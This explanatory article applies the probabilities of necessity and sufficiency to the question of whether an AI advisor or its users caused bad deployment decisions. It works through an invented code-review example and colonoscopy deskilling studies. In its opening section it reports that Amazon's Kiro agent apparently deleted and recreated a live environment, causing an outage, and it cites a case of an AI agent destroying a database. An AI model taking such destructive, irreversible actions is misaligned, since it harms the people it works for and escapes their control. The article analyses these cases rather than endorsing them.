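# Attributing bad deployment decisions to an AI advisor or to its users with the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

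## What it means to say that the AI caused a bad decision

The probabilities of causation are three measures of how likely it is that one event caused another. Epidemiologists use the best known of them to estimate whether an exposure, such as radiation, caused a particular person's illness, and lawyers argue over it in lawsuits. The same measures apply when a person makes a decision on the recommendation of an AI system, called an AI advisor. If the decision turns out badly, the advice may have caused it, or the person might have decided badly anyway. The probabilities of causation express how likely the first possibility is, more often as a range than as a single number.

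Companies and journalists already argue in public about whether an AI caused a bad decision. In December 2025, a cost-tracking service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, went down in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It wrote that a role, which is a bundle of permissions, had the wrong settings, and that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or with manual work.

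The two accounts agree on much of what happened but disagree about what would have happened if the same job had been done without Kiro. Amazon's defence holds only if an engineer working by hand, under the same faulty permissions, would have brought down the same service. Anyone who blames Kiro has to suppose that the engineer would have made a smaller repair and left the environment in place. Amazon says that the failure *could* have come from manual work, but this shows only that Kiro was not the sole possible cause. To clear Kiro, Amazon has to claim that the failure *would* have happened that day anyway, or probably would have.

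Kiro made the changes itself, so a dispute three weeks later is a better example of an AI acting as an advisor. Amazon's shopping site had suffered several outages in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the first version of an internal document on the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the version that reached the meeting left this out. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company nonetheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and described it as a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that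 this is a poor defence, because the tool's advice was bad even though it was an engineer who acted on it.

Amazon's position makes sense if the engineer, without the tool, would have opened the same wiki page and made the same mistake. It fails if the engineer would have asked a colleague who knew that the page was out of date. Amazon's statement offers no evidence either way. (Its point about the spread of the error is a separate one, and a tool and its user can both be necessary to a single failure.)

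### Four kinds of case

Suppose a software team decides whether to release each code change to customers or hold it back. An AI reviewer reads some of the changes first and recommends one or the other. Each choice is a deployment decision, meaning a decision that a person makes while using an AI system in live work. Before looking at any results, the team agreed to count a decision as bad if someone released a change with a serious fault or held back a sound one.

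For every change, the decision has two potential outcomes, one with the reviewer's advice and one without it. Each can be good or bad, so there are four kinds of case. The counts in the table are invented.

| Kind of case | With the advice | Without the advice | Invented count per 1,000 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad either way | bad | bad | 60 |
| Caused bad decision | bad | good | 40 |
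| Prevented bad decision | good | bad | 140 |
| Good either way | good | good | 760 |

In a caused bad decision, for example, an engineer is uneasy about a change to the payment code and would have held it, but releases it after the reviewer reports that the existing tests cover the risk, and payments fail. The reviewer prevents a bad decision when, for example, it flags a missing check in a change that a hurried engineer is about to release. A change is bad either way when, for example, it contains a rare timing fault that the engineer would have missed alone and the reviewer misses too.

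This reviewer is useful. The team would make 200 bad decisions per 1,000 without its advice, and 100 with its advice on every change. But the reviewer also causes 40 bad decisions that the team would not otherwise have made. An average improvement can hide such harm because the reviewer prevents more bad decisions than it causes.

The trouble is that nobody can fill in both outcome columns for the same change. Once an engineer has read the advice, there is no way to find out what that engineer would have done on that morning without having read it. Asking afterwards comes too late, because the engineer now knows the advice and perhaps the result. Giving the change to a colleague tests a different person. So the team's records contain one potential outcome per change, and each record is compatible with two kinds of case:

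| | The decision was bad | The decision was good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person had the advice | caused, or bad either way | prevented, or good either way |
| The person had no advice | prevented, or bad either way | caused, or good either way |

The Amazon engineer belongs in the top left cell, and the quarrel is over which half of it.

The rates of bad decisions with and without the advice don't determine how many the advice caused. Suppose the team gives the advice on a random half of its changes, and finds bad decisions in 10% of the advised half and 20% of the other. The invented table produces exactly those rates, but so does a table with 100 changes bad either way, 100 prevented, 800 good either way and none caused. In the first table the advice caused 40 of every 100 bad decisions made with it, and in the second it caused none.

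Published comparisons of AI and human work have the same limit. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the code-review firm CodeRabbit, which analysed 470 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and found roughly 1.7 times as many issues in AI-authored code as in human-written code. This figure compares the two groups overall, so it doesn't show whether a human author would have made the same mistake in a particular faulty AI-authored change.

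Some statisticians, including A. P. Dawid, have objected to assigning a joint probability to two outcomes that nobody can observe together. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, answer with a structural model. In the running example, such a model contains a background situation, which covers everything that bears on the decision (the fault in the code, the engineer's experience, how late it is), and a rule that determines the result from the situation and whether advice was given. For any given situation, the rule gives one result with the advice and one without. The team is unsure which situation it is in. The share of situations in which the result is bad with the advice and good without it is then a definite number, even if nobody can measure it. This answer works if the situation settles the result, but human decisions may depend partly on chance.

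### Necessity, sufficiency and both together

Let X = 1 if the person had the advice and X = 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the decision was bad and Y = 0 if it was good. Write Y₁ for the potential outcome with the advice and Y₀ for the potential outcome without it. A caused bad decision is a case with Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0. For now, assume a coin toss decides which changes get the advice, so that half the changes in each row of the four-way table get it and half don't.

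The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability, among bad decisions made with the advice, that the decision would have been good without it:

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes three steps for evaluating such an expression: abduction, action and deduction. In abduction, the team uses what it knows about this change, which had the advice and went badly. It can rule out every situation in which an advised decision would have gone well, which leaves only the rows "bad either way" and "caused". In action, the team removes the advice and leaves everything else as it was, including the code, the engineer and the deadline. In deduction, it works out what would have happened under those conditions. Of 500 advised changes, 50 go badly, with 30 in the "bad either way" row and 20 in the "caused" row. Only those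 20 would have gone well without the advice, so PN is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

The probability of necessity applies to a failure that has already happened. People reviewing an incident want to know it, as does a court asking whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. In the invented team, someone who blames the reviewer for a randomly chosen bad decision made with its advice will be wrong more than half the time.

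"Caused" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, illustrate the difference with a group of military personnel exposed to radiation in a weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, but only those six people would have been free of the disease at the 20-year mark without it. If it instead produced six cases outright and had nothing to do with the other 18, six cases would again have been absent without it, but it contributed only to those six. Greenland and Robins call the cases that would not have occurred by then without the exposure *excess* cases, and all those in which exposure played a part *etiologic* cases. Even a perfect comparison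 group reveals only the number of excess cases.

PN counts only excess cases, meaning bad decisions that would not have happened without the AI's advice. An engineer may release a faulty change because the AI reviewer recommended it, when a clean test run would have persuaded the engineer to release it anyway. PN excludes this case because the decision would have been bad even without the advice. The incident with the outdated wiki could be of this type. If so, the people who say that the tool led the engineer astray and the people who say that it made no difference would both be right.

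The second measure starts from decisions that went well. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability, among good decisions made without the advice, that the advice would have turned them bad:

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Of the 500 unadvised changes in the example, 400 turn out well. With the advice, 380 of these would still have turned out well and 20 would have turned out badly, so PS is 20 out of 400, or 5%. This number is relevant to a manager considering the reviewer for a team that works without it, because it measures the risk that advice would spoil changes that would otherwise turn out well. Tian and Pearl require the background situation to stay the same between the time of the data and the time of the decision, which they find reasonable for a patient's constitution and much less so for an economy. An AI advisor is probably more like the economy, because its maker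 replaces the model and its users learn when to distrust it.

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can differ widely, as two of Pearl's examples show. A shot fired at someone from 1,000 metres will rarely hit, so its PS is tiny. But if it hits and kills the person, the shot was necessary for the death, and nobody would excuse the shooter because the odds were low. Oxygen, by contrast, is necessary for every fire in a room, but people name the struck match as the explanation because oxygen without a match hardly ever produces a fire. The invented reviewer is somewhat like the distant shooter, with a 5% chance of spoiling a good decision (PS) but a 40% chance of being behind a given bad one (PN). A low PS therefore doesn't settle whether the reviewer caused a particular failure.

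The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) drops the conditions and covers the whole population. It is the share of all cases that would be bad with the advice and good without it:

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

That is simply the "caused" row, 40 in 1,000 or 4%, and it shows how much harm of this kind the advice can do across all the team's work. The three measures are connected. A case of the "caused" kind shows up in the records either as a bad decision with the advice or as a good decision without it, so Tian and Pearl can write

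PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

With the invented figures this comes to 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.04, as it should.

None of the three measures counts the 140 bad decisions the reviewer prevents, because Y stands for a bad decision. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Xie and Li instead let Y stand for staying healthy, so their PNS for a vaccine is the share of people who would stay healthy with it and fall ill without it. Anyone deciding whether to keep the AI reviewer should compute the measures both for the bad decisions it causes and for those it prevents.

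### Exogeneity, monotonicity and sharp bounds

The coin toss in those calculations made the advice *exogenous*, which means that whether a case gets the advice is unrelated to how it would turn out with or without it. Real teams seldom decide at random whether to get advice. Suppose people ask for it when they feel unsure, and that they ask on 30 of the 40 changes where the advice would do harm and on 30 of the 60 that are bad either way. PN is then 30 out of 60, or 50%, although the four-way table for the 1,000 changes is the same as before. These figures are also invented, but in general PN depends on which cases get the advice, because it describes only those cases, and they may differ from the rest.

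A second assumption, *monotonicity*, is that the advice never turns a decision that would have been bad into a good one, so the "prevented" row of the table is empty. Tian and Pearl also call it "no prevention", the epidemiologists' term for the assumption that exposure to a risk factor helps nobody. This is easy to accept for many poisons. But the invented reviewer violates it by preventing 140 bad decisions in every 1,000 changes, and any useful AI advisor will also prevent some.

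If both assumptions hold, ordinary outcome rates determine PN, PS and PNS exactly. Otherwise, the data generally give only a range for each. *Sharp bounds* are the ends of the narrowest range that the data and the stated assumptions allow.

James Robins and Sander Greenland gave PN a counterfactual definition in 1989, calling it the "probability of causation". Ten years later, Pearl derived PN, PS and PNS from structural models and worked out when experimental and observational data can determine their values or at least bound them. Tian and Pearl then narrowed those bounds, weakened the assumptions behind them and proved that the new bounds are sharp.

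## Fixing the cause, the alternative and the standard for a bad decision

In the formulas for PN, PS and PNS, X stands for the advice and Y for a bad decision, and both need exact definitions. The same failure can count as caused by the AI under one definition and not under another. An analyst should write the definitions down before computing anything, because anyone who has already seen the results can pick the definition that suits the vendor or the user.

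### The cause

So far, the cause has been whether the engineer saw the AI reviewer's advice on a change. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines the cause the same way. The AI produces a recommendation for every case, and chance determines whether the human decision-maker sees it. Since a person still makes every decision, an organisation can run such a trial even where the law doesn't let a machine decide, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with bail hearings in Wisconsin. The software team could run one by hiding the reviewer's output on a random half of its changes.

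The method requires that the advice affect the outcome only through the decision. In a court, this assumption fails if the judge mentions the recommendation and the arrestee behaves differently because of it. In the software team, it would fail if the engineers on call watched a release less closely because the AI had approved it. A small fault could then grow into an outage even though the engineer would have released the change with or without the advice.

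Comparing decisions made with and without the advice lumps good advice together with bad. After an incident, people usually complain more specifically that the advice was *wrong*. The cause is then wrong advice as opposed to right advice. This definition isolates the AI's errors, so it suits a developer who wants to know their effect. It is harder to study because no sensible team would deliberately give its engineers wrong advice on live changes. Researchers can do so with old changes in a laboratory, but the engineers there have no real deadline and no customers to let down.

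An organisation can also treat its own adoption of the tool as the cause. Adoption may lead the team to push through more changes a day, drop its second human reviewer or write fewer tests, and hiding the advice on a single change undoes none of this. A company asking whether it should have bought the tool needs to know the effect of adoption. But it cannot observe the same period both with and without the tool, so a good estimate requires data from many teams that adopt it at different times.

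In Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, the counterfactual depends on how we define the cause. If the cause is seeing the advice, we ask whether the engineer would have found the same wiki page alone. If it is the advice being wrong, we ask whether the engineer would have followed accurate instructions. If it is adopting the tool, we ask whether the company would have kept the page up to date, or kept an experienced colleague nearby, without the tool.

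### The alternative

The advice must also be compared with an alternative. Suppose the AI reviewer recommends releasing a change, the engineer releases it, and it fails, but the engineer would have released it without the reviewer's help. The table compares the advice with four alternatives.

| Alternative | What the engineer would have done | Was the AI's advice necessary for the failure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
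| No advice | released the change | No |
| The previous tool, which would also have passed it | released the change | No |
| Another model, whose warning this engineer would have ignored | released the change | No |
| Correct advice, which the engineer would have followed | held the change | Yes |

A defender of the AI can truthfully say that it made no difference, and a critic can truthfully say that its mistake let the failure happen, because the defender compares its advice with no advice and the critic compares it with correct advice. Similarly, if a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, the owner is no worse off than with no alarm, but may lose a house that a working alarm would have saved.

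The choice of alternative can change PN a great deal. In the invented four-way table, 100 decisions made with the advice were bad. The advice caused 40 of them, and the other 60 would have been bad without it too. Suppose the advice was wrong in all 40 of the cases it caused and in 45 of the other 60, and that the engineer would have followed correct advice in each of these 85 cases. PN is still 40% if the alternative is no advice, but it is 85% if the alternative is correct advice. The higher figure includes 45 bad decisions that the AI only failed to prevent.

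Comparing the advice with no advice tests whether the person would have gone wrong anyway, and it matches a trial that hides the advice at random. This comparison becomes artificial once nobody does the job without some tool, and the previous tool is then a more realistic alternative. The previous tool is also the right alternative for judging an upgrade. A buyer choosing between two products will want to compare their advice directly. The buyer can often run the other model on the same change, but this doesn't show what the engineer would have done with its answer. Comparing the advice with correct advice is useful for measuring the harm from the AI's mistakes, but it holds the AI to a standard that no real reviewer meets. In the running example, the team uses no advice as the alternative.

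### The standard

A bad decision differs from a bad outcome. An engineer may release a change with a serious fault that no customer happens to trigger, or release a sound change on the day a data centre loses power. If Y stands for an outage, the calculated probabilities depend on this kind of luck and on everything that happens after the release, including how quickly someone repairs the damage. But outages are easy to count, and they are what customers care about.

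The team in the running example judges the decision instead, by whether the change had a serious fault. This standard uses hindsight, because a fault counts even if nobody could have known about it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also judge a bail decision in hindsight, by what the arrestee would do if released, which the judge can't know at the time.

The team could instead ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the person could have known. This seems fairer to the engineer and is closer to what people mean by a mistake. The team would need assessors who don't know how the release turned out, since knowing that a change failed makes its faults look obvious.

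But this standard can produce an odd result when the AI's advice is part of what the person knows. Suppose the AI correctly warns of a fault, and the engineer ignores the warning and releases the change. The release was unreasonable given the warning, but the engineer would have made the same release without it, and that would have been reasonable. By the definition of PN, the advice caused a bad decision, although it was correct and changed only how the decision is graded. The team can avoid this by judging both potential outcomes against the same information, or by judging them in hindsight. Hindsight is probably better for measuring causation, and anyone assigning blame later can consider what was knowable at the time.

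### Held changes and selective labels

Under the team's standard, people eventually find out whether releasing a change was right. But if the engineer holds a change, it never reaches customers, and nobody learns whether it would have failed. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label of right or wrong. The same problem arises in bail hearings, where a judge who requires cash bail doesn't find out how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it.

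Suppose every serious fault in a released change is discovered, and the team hides the advice on a random half of its changes. The results below are invented and are given per 1,000 changes in each half.

| | With the advice | Without the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released, serious fault | 70 | 120 |
| Released, sound | 770 | 720 |
| Held, condition unknown | 160 | 160 |

The team can't count the sound changes that it wrongly held. But the changes were divided at random, so both halves should contain about the same number of sound ones. With the advice, engineers released 50 more sound changes, so they must have wrongly held 50 fewer. They also released 50 fewer faulty changes. The advice therefore reduced bad decisions by 100 per 1,000, even though nobody knows whether any particular held change was sound. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this reasoning to show that such a trial determines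 the *difference* between the two error rates but neither rate on its own.

To calculate PN, the team needs to know how many bad decisions it made with the advice, as well as the difference. At least 770 of every 1,000 changes must be sound, because engineers with the advice released that many sound changes. At most 880 can be sound, which is the number if every change held without the advice was sound. Bad decisions could therefore number from 70 to 180 per 1,000 with the advice, and from 170 to 280 without it. The figures of 100 and 200 given earlier lie inside these ranges, but the release records alone don't establish them.

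The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the held changes. The team might pick half of the 160 changes held without the advice and run each one against a copy of the live system, or release it to a few internal users. If 40 of the 80 are sound, the team can estimate that it wrongly held 80 of the 160. That puts the total number of sound changes at 800, so engineers with the advice wrongly held about 30. An audit of the other half would check this estimate. The sample has to be random because engineers would probably choose changes they already doubted. A copy of the live system won't expose every fault, so some changes that pass the audit would still have failed for customers.

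Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe studies that use differences in strictness between decision-makers. If the software team assigns changes to engineers more or less at random, a lenient engineer's releases give some idea of what would have happened to changes that a strict colleague holds. This requires nothing extra, but the team learns little about changes that every engineer would hold.

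A team can also narrow its standard to count only faulty releases as bad decisions, which leaves no labels missing. But an AI that recommended holding every change would then look perfect if the engineers always obeyed it.

### The reference group

PN is a frequency in a group, but people usually want to know about one failure. The analyst has to pick a group to represent that failure, and the answer depends on the choice. Suppose that 30 of the 40 caused bad decisions in the invented table, and 10 of the 60 that were bad either way, involved payment code. PN is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, for bad decisions about payment code and 10 out of 60, or about 17%, for all other bad decisions. The figure for the whole team, 40%, describes neither kind well.

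The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised this difficulty in a 1999 article on the swine flu vaccine. According to Tian and Pearl, Freedman and Stark argue that epidemiological evidence may not prove what caused one plaintiff's illness, because it can't account for everything particular to that plaintiff. They imply that a court should instead look at a smaller group who share the plaintiff's characteristics.

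Tian and Pearl reply that this demand, taken to the extreme, reduces PN to zero or one. Once the description contains every relevant detail, only one situation fits it, and in that situation the exposure either made the difference or didn't. They doubt that lawmakers meant this by "more probable than not". On their reading, a court should use the most specific features for which it has reliable data and ignore features for which it has no data. They add that PN already takes account of the plaintiff's exposure and injury, whereas the average effect of an exposure also covers people who were never exposed or never fell ill.

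This is a sensible rule for a court that has to reach a verdict, but it makes the answer depend on what somebody chose to record. A failed payment release gets a PN of 75% if the software team logs the type of each change and 40% if it doesn't, so a vendor might well prefer the less detailed log.

Narrower groups also contain fewer cases. The team may have thousands of changes on record but only three by a new engineer, to payment code, late on a Friday, and a frequency based on three cases is very unreliable. The analyst should choose the features that define the group before seeing how that choice affects the answer. The features should also have been settled before the advice appeared, such as the type of code or the engineer's experience, because the analyst has to find matching cases among changes reviewed without advice.

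### A baseline that moves

Comparing advice with no advice assumes that a person's unaided skill stays the same, but people who work with an AI for months may get worse at working without it. A failure that "would have happened anyway" might then be one that the engineer would have avoided a year earlier.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen, and the centres switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.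 The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. That was about three points higher than on days without the AI in the same period, but about three points lower than before the AI was adopted. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they show how the sign of an effect can depend on whether the cause is the advice or the adoption of the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the control groups had grown used to it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this hard to support without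 checking in each trial whether those doctors had used AI before.

The fall may have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also asks whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits. Zhou points out that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which can strongly affect what they find.

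In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise a task less once a tool reliably does it, and direct their attention elsewhere. They don't think this is harmful in itself, provided hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

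Two other studies found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI held steady among doctors with low initial detection rates and improved among those with high ones. This study is closer to the Polish comparison than the other one is, since the doctors were still using AI in other examinations. But over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

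In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, appearing while doctors use AI regularly and fading after they stop. If so, their results and the Polish ones could both be right.

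There is less evidence about software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, while those without one scored 67%. The engineers with the assistant learned less rather than losing a skill they already had, but they will also know less if they later have to work without it. Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

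Even a modest loss of skill could change the attribution. Suppose that if the team had never adopted the AI reviewer, its engineers would have kept more of their skill and made good decisions in 25 of the 60 cases in the "bad either way" row of the invented table. Suppose they would also have made good decisions in the 40 cases where the advice caused a bad one. PN is still 40% with advice as the cause, but it is 65% with adoption as the cause. The team can't discover this by hiding the advice on random changes, because engineers with the same weakened skills handle the changes with and without advice. The team would need records of unaided decisions from before adoption, or a comparable team that started using the reviewer later.

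## Computing the bounds from trial data and field data

A team's records never show which of the four kinds a change belongs to, but they rule out many ways of filling in the four-way table. The analyst finds the bounds on PN, PS and PNS by considering every table the records still allow. *Trial data* come from changes where chance decided whether the engineer saw the advice. *Field data* come from ordinary work, where engineers choose when to consult the AI. Tian and Pearl derived the bounds for each source and for the two combined.

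This section uses new invented numbers for a team whose AI reviewer helps less than the earlier one. In this team's trial, engineers made 120 bad decisions on 1,000 changes with the advice and 150 on 1,000 changes without it. In this example, the team has audited its held changes, so these counts include sound changes that engineers wrongly held.

### The trial alone

Write r₁ for the rate of bad decisions with the advice (0.12) and r₀ for the rate without it (0.15). With the advice, the bad decisions are the caused ones and those that are bad either way. Without it, they are the prevented ones and, again, those that are bad either way. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the cases that are bad either way:

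caused share − prevented share = r₁ − r₀ = −0.03

So the reviewer prevents 30 more bad decisions per 1,000 than it causes, but it could cause anywhere from none to 120.

The general bounds follow from this. The caused share, PNS, is at least r₁ − r₀ and can't be negative. It is at most r₁, because every caused case is bad with the advice, and at most 1 − r₀, because every caused case is good without it. Since chance assigned the advice, dividing PNS by r₁ gives PN, and dividing it by 1 − r₀ gives PS:

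max(0, r₁ − r₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀)

max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

max(0, r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

For the invented trial, PNS lies between 0 and 0.12 and PS between 0 and about 0.14. PN lies between 0 and 1, so the trial alone gives no information about whether the advice caused any single failure. A larger trial wouldn't narrow this range, because the lower bound on PN is zero for any AI that reduces the overall rate of bad decisions, and the upper bound is one unless the rates with and without the AI add up to more than 100%.

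The trial would be more informative if the reviewer did harm on average. If there were 150 bad decisions per 1,000 with the advice and 120 without it, the advice would have to have caused at least 30 of the 150, so PN would be at least 20%. Robins and Greenland first derived these bounds on PN. Epidemiologists usually write the lower bound as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *risk ratio*, r₁ divided by r₀. The lower bound exceeds one half when the risk ratio exceeds 2, a threshold that courts have often used.

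All three formulas assume exogeneity, so they hold for failures within the trial but not for failures in ordinary work, where engineers decide when to consult the advisor.

### Why field data add anything

People who choose a treatment differ from people who avoid it. Researchers who run trials tend to distrust field data for this reason, but Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that the difference is useful here. They imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing to anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A survey then finds that nobody died among patients who were free to choose, whether or not they took the drug. If the drug did nothing, 10% of these patients should have died whatever they chose. So the drug must affect some people, and the patients must somehow have known which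 choice was safe for them.

If instead everyone who chose the drug in the survey died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug can't save anybody. A patient it could save would survive with it and die without it, so no such patient could be in either group.

Engineers' choices about when to consult an AI reviewer can carry the same sort of information. Suppose the invented team also logs its ordinary work, and finds the following per 1,000 changes:

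| | Bad decision | Good decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer consulted the AI | 100 | 500 |
| Engineer did not consult it | 80 | 320 |

Engineers who consulted the reviewer made bad decisions on about 17% of changes, compared with 20% for those who didn't. A manager who looked at this log and the trial would conclude from both that the reviewer helps.

### Eight unknown shares

Divide each of the four kinds of case by whether the engineer consulted the AI. This gives eight shares that add up to one. Let b, c, p and g stand for the shares that are bad either way, caused, prevented and good either way, with a subscript 1 for changes on which the engineer consulted the AI and 0 for the rest. Each count in the records fixes the sum of some of these shares:

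| Source | What the team counted | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field | consulted, bad | b₁ + c₁ = 0.10 |
| Field | consulted, good | p₁ + g₁ = 0.50 |
| Field | not consulted, bad | b₀ + p₀ = 0.08 |
| Field | not consulted, good | c₀ + g₀ = 0.32 |
| Trial | bad with the advice | b₁ + c₁ + b₀ + c₀ = 0.12 |
| Trial | bad without the advice | b₁ + p₁ + b₀ + p₀ = 0.15 |

The trial constraints include all 1,000 changes, because the trial shows what would happen if everybody had the advice or nobody did. No share can be negative. Six equations can't determine eight unknowns, so many solutions remain, and each solution gives its own value for the three measures:

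PN = c₁ / 0.10, PS = c₀ / 0.32, PNS = c₁ + c₀

Finding the smallest and largest value of each is a *linear programme*, a problem of minimising or maximising a sum under constraints that are also sums. Spreadsheet software can solve one this small. The table shows the solutions with the fewest and the most caused bad decisions, per 1,000 changes.

| Kind of case | Fewest caused: consulted | Fewest caused: not consulted | Most caused: consulted | Most caused: not consulted |
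| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad either way | 70 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Caused bad decision | 30 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Prevented bad decision | 0 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Good either way | 500 | 320 | 430 | 300 |

Both solutions reproduce every count in the trial and the field log. In one, the advice caused 30 of the 100 bad decisions that followed it, and in the other it caused all 100. PN therefore lies between 0.30 and 1, PS between 0 and 0.0625 (20 out of 320), and PNS between 0.03 and 0.12.

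These bounds are sharp because a complete table that fits all the data exists at each end, so any narrower range would exclude a value that the data allow. Xie and Li use such tables in *On the Tightness of Bounds for Probabilities of Causation* to prove that the bounds on PNS are sharp for every possible combination of trial and field results. Tian and Pearl had relied on a computer program by Alexander Balke, which solves the linear programme with symbols in place of numbers to produce general formulas.

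An analyst who knows more can add more constraints. In *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, Xie and Li (2026) derive constraints from background characteristics of the cases and from incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another. Each added constraint either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

### Deriving the lower bound on PN

The lower bound of 30% needs no software. It follows from the trial's no-advice group and the field log:

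1. In the trial, 150 of every 1,000 changes went badly without the advice. So if nobody in the field had consulted the AI, 150 of every 1,000 changes would have gone badly there too.
2. Of those 150, the field log already contains 80, the changes on which the engineer didn't consult the AI and decided badly.
3. The remaining 70 must be among the changes on which the engineer did consult it.
4. With the advice, 100 of those changes went badly. At most 70 of the 100 would have gone badly without it.
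5. At least 30 of the 100 would therefore have gone well without the advice, so PN is at least 30%.

In symbols, with P for the field data, step 3 is P(X = 1, Y₀ = 1) = r₀ − P(X = 0, Y = 1). Subtracting this from P(X = 1, Y = 1), the share of cases that had the advice and went badly, leaves P(Y = 1) − r₀. This is the smallest possible share of cases that had the advice, went badly and would have gone well without it. Dividing it by P(X = 1, Y = 1) gives the lower bound.

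The upper bound comes from the good decisions. Without the advice, 850 changes would have gone well, and 320 of these are changes on which nobody consulted the AI. The other 530 are more than enough to include all 100 failures, so PN could be 1. The full bounds are:

max{0, [P(Y = 1) − r₀] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [(1 − r₀) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)}

max{0, [r₁ − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, [r₁ − P(X = 1, Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)}

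For PNS there are four candidates at each end:

PNS ≥ max{0, r₁ − r₀, P(Y = 1) − r₀, r₁ − P(Y = 1)}

PNS ≤ min{r₁, 1 − r₀, P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0), r₁ − r₀ + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1)}

With the invented figures, the lower candidates are 0, −0.03, 0.03 and −0.06, and the upper candidates are 0.12, 0.85, 0.42 and 0.55. The largest lower candidate and the smallest upper candidate give a range of 0.03 to 0.12.

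### How a helpful tool can cause at least 30% of the failures that follow its advice

Using the reviewer's advice on every change lowers the rate of bad decisions from 15% to 12%. Yet in the field, the advice caused at least 30% of the failures that followed it. Splitting the 1,000 changes by whether the engineer chose to consult the reviewer shows how both can be true.

| | Bad with the advice | Bad without the advice |
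| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 changes on which the engineer consults | 100 | 70 |
| 400 changes on which the engineer does not | 20 | 80 |
| All 1,000 changes | 120 | 150 |

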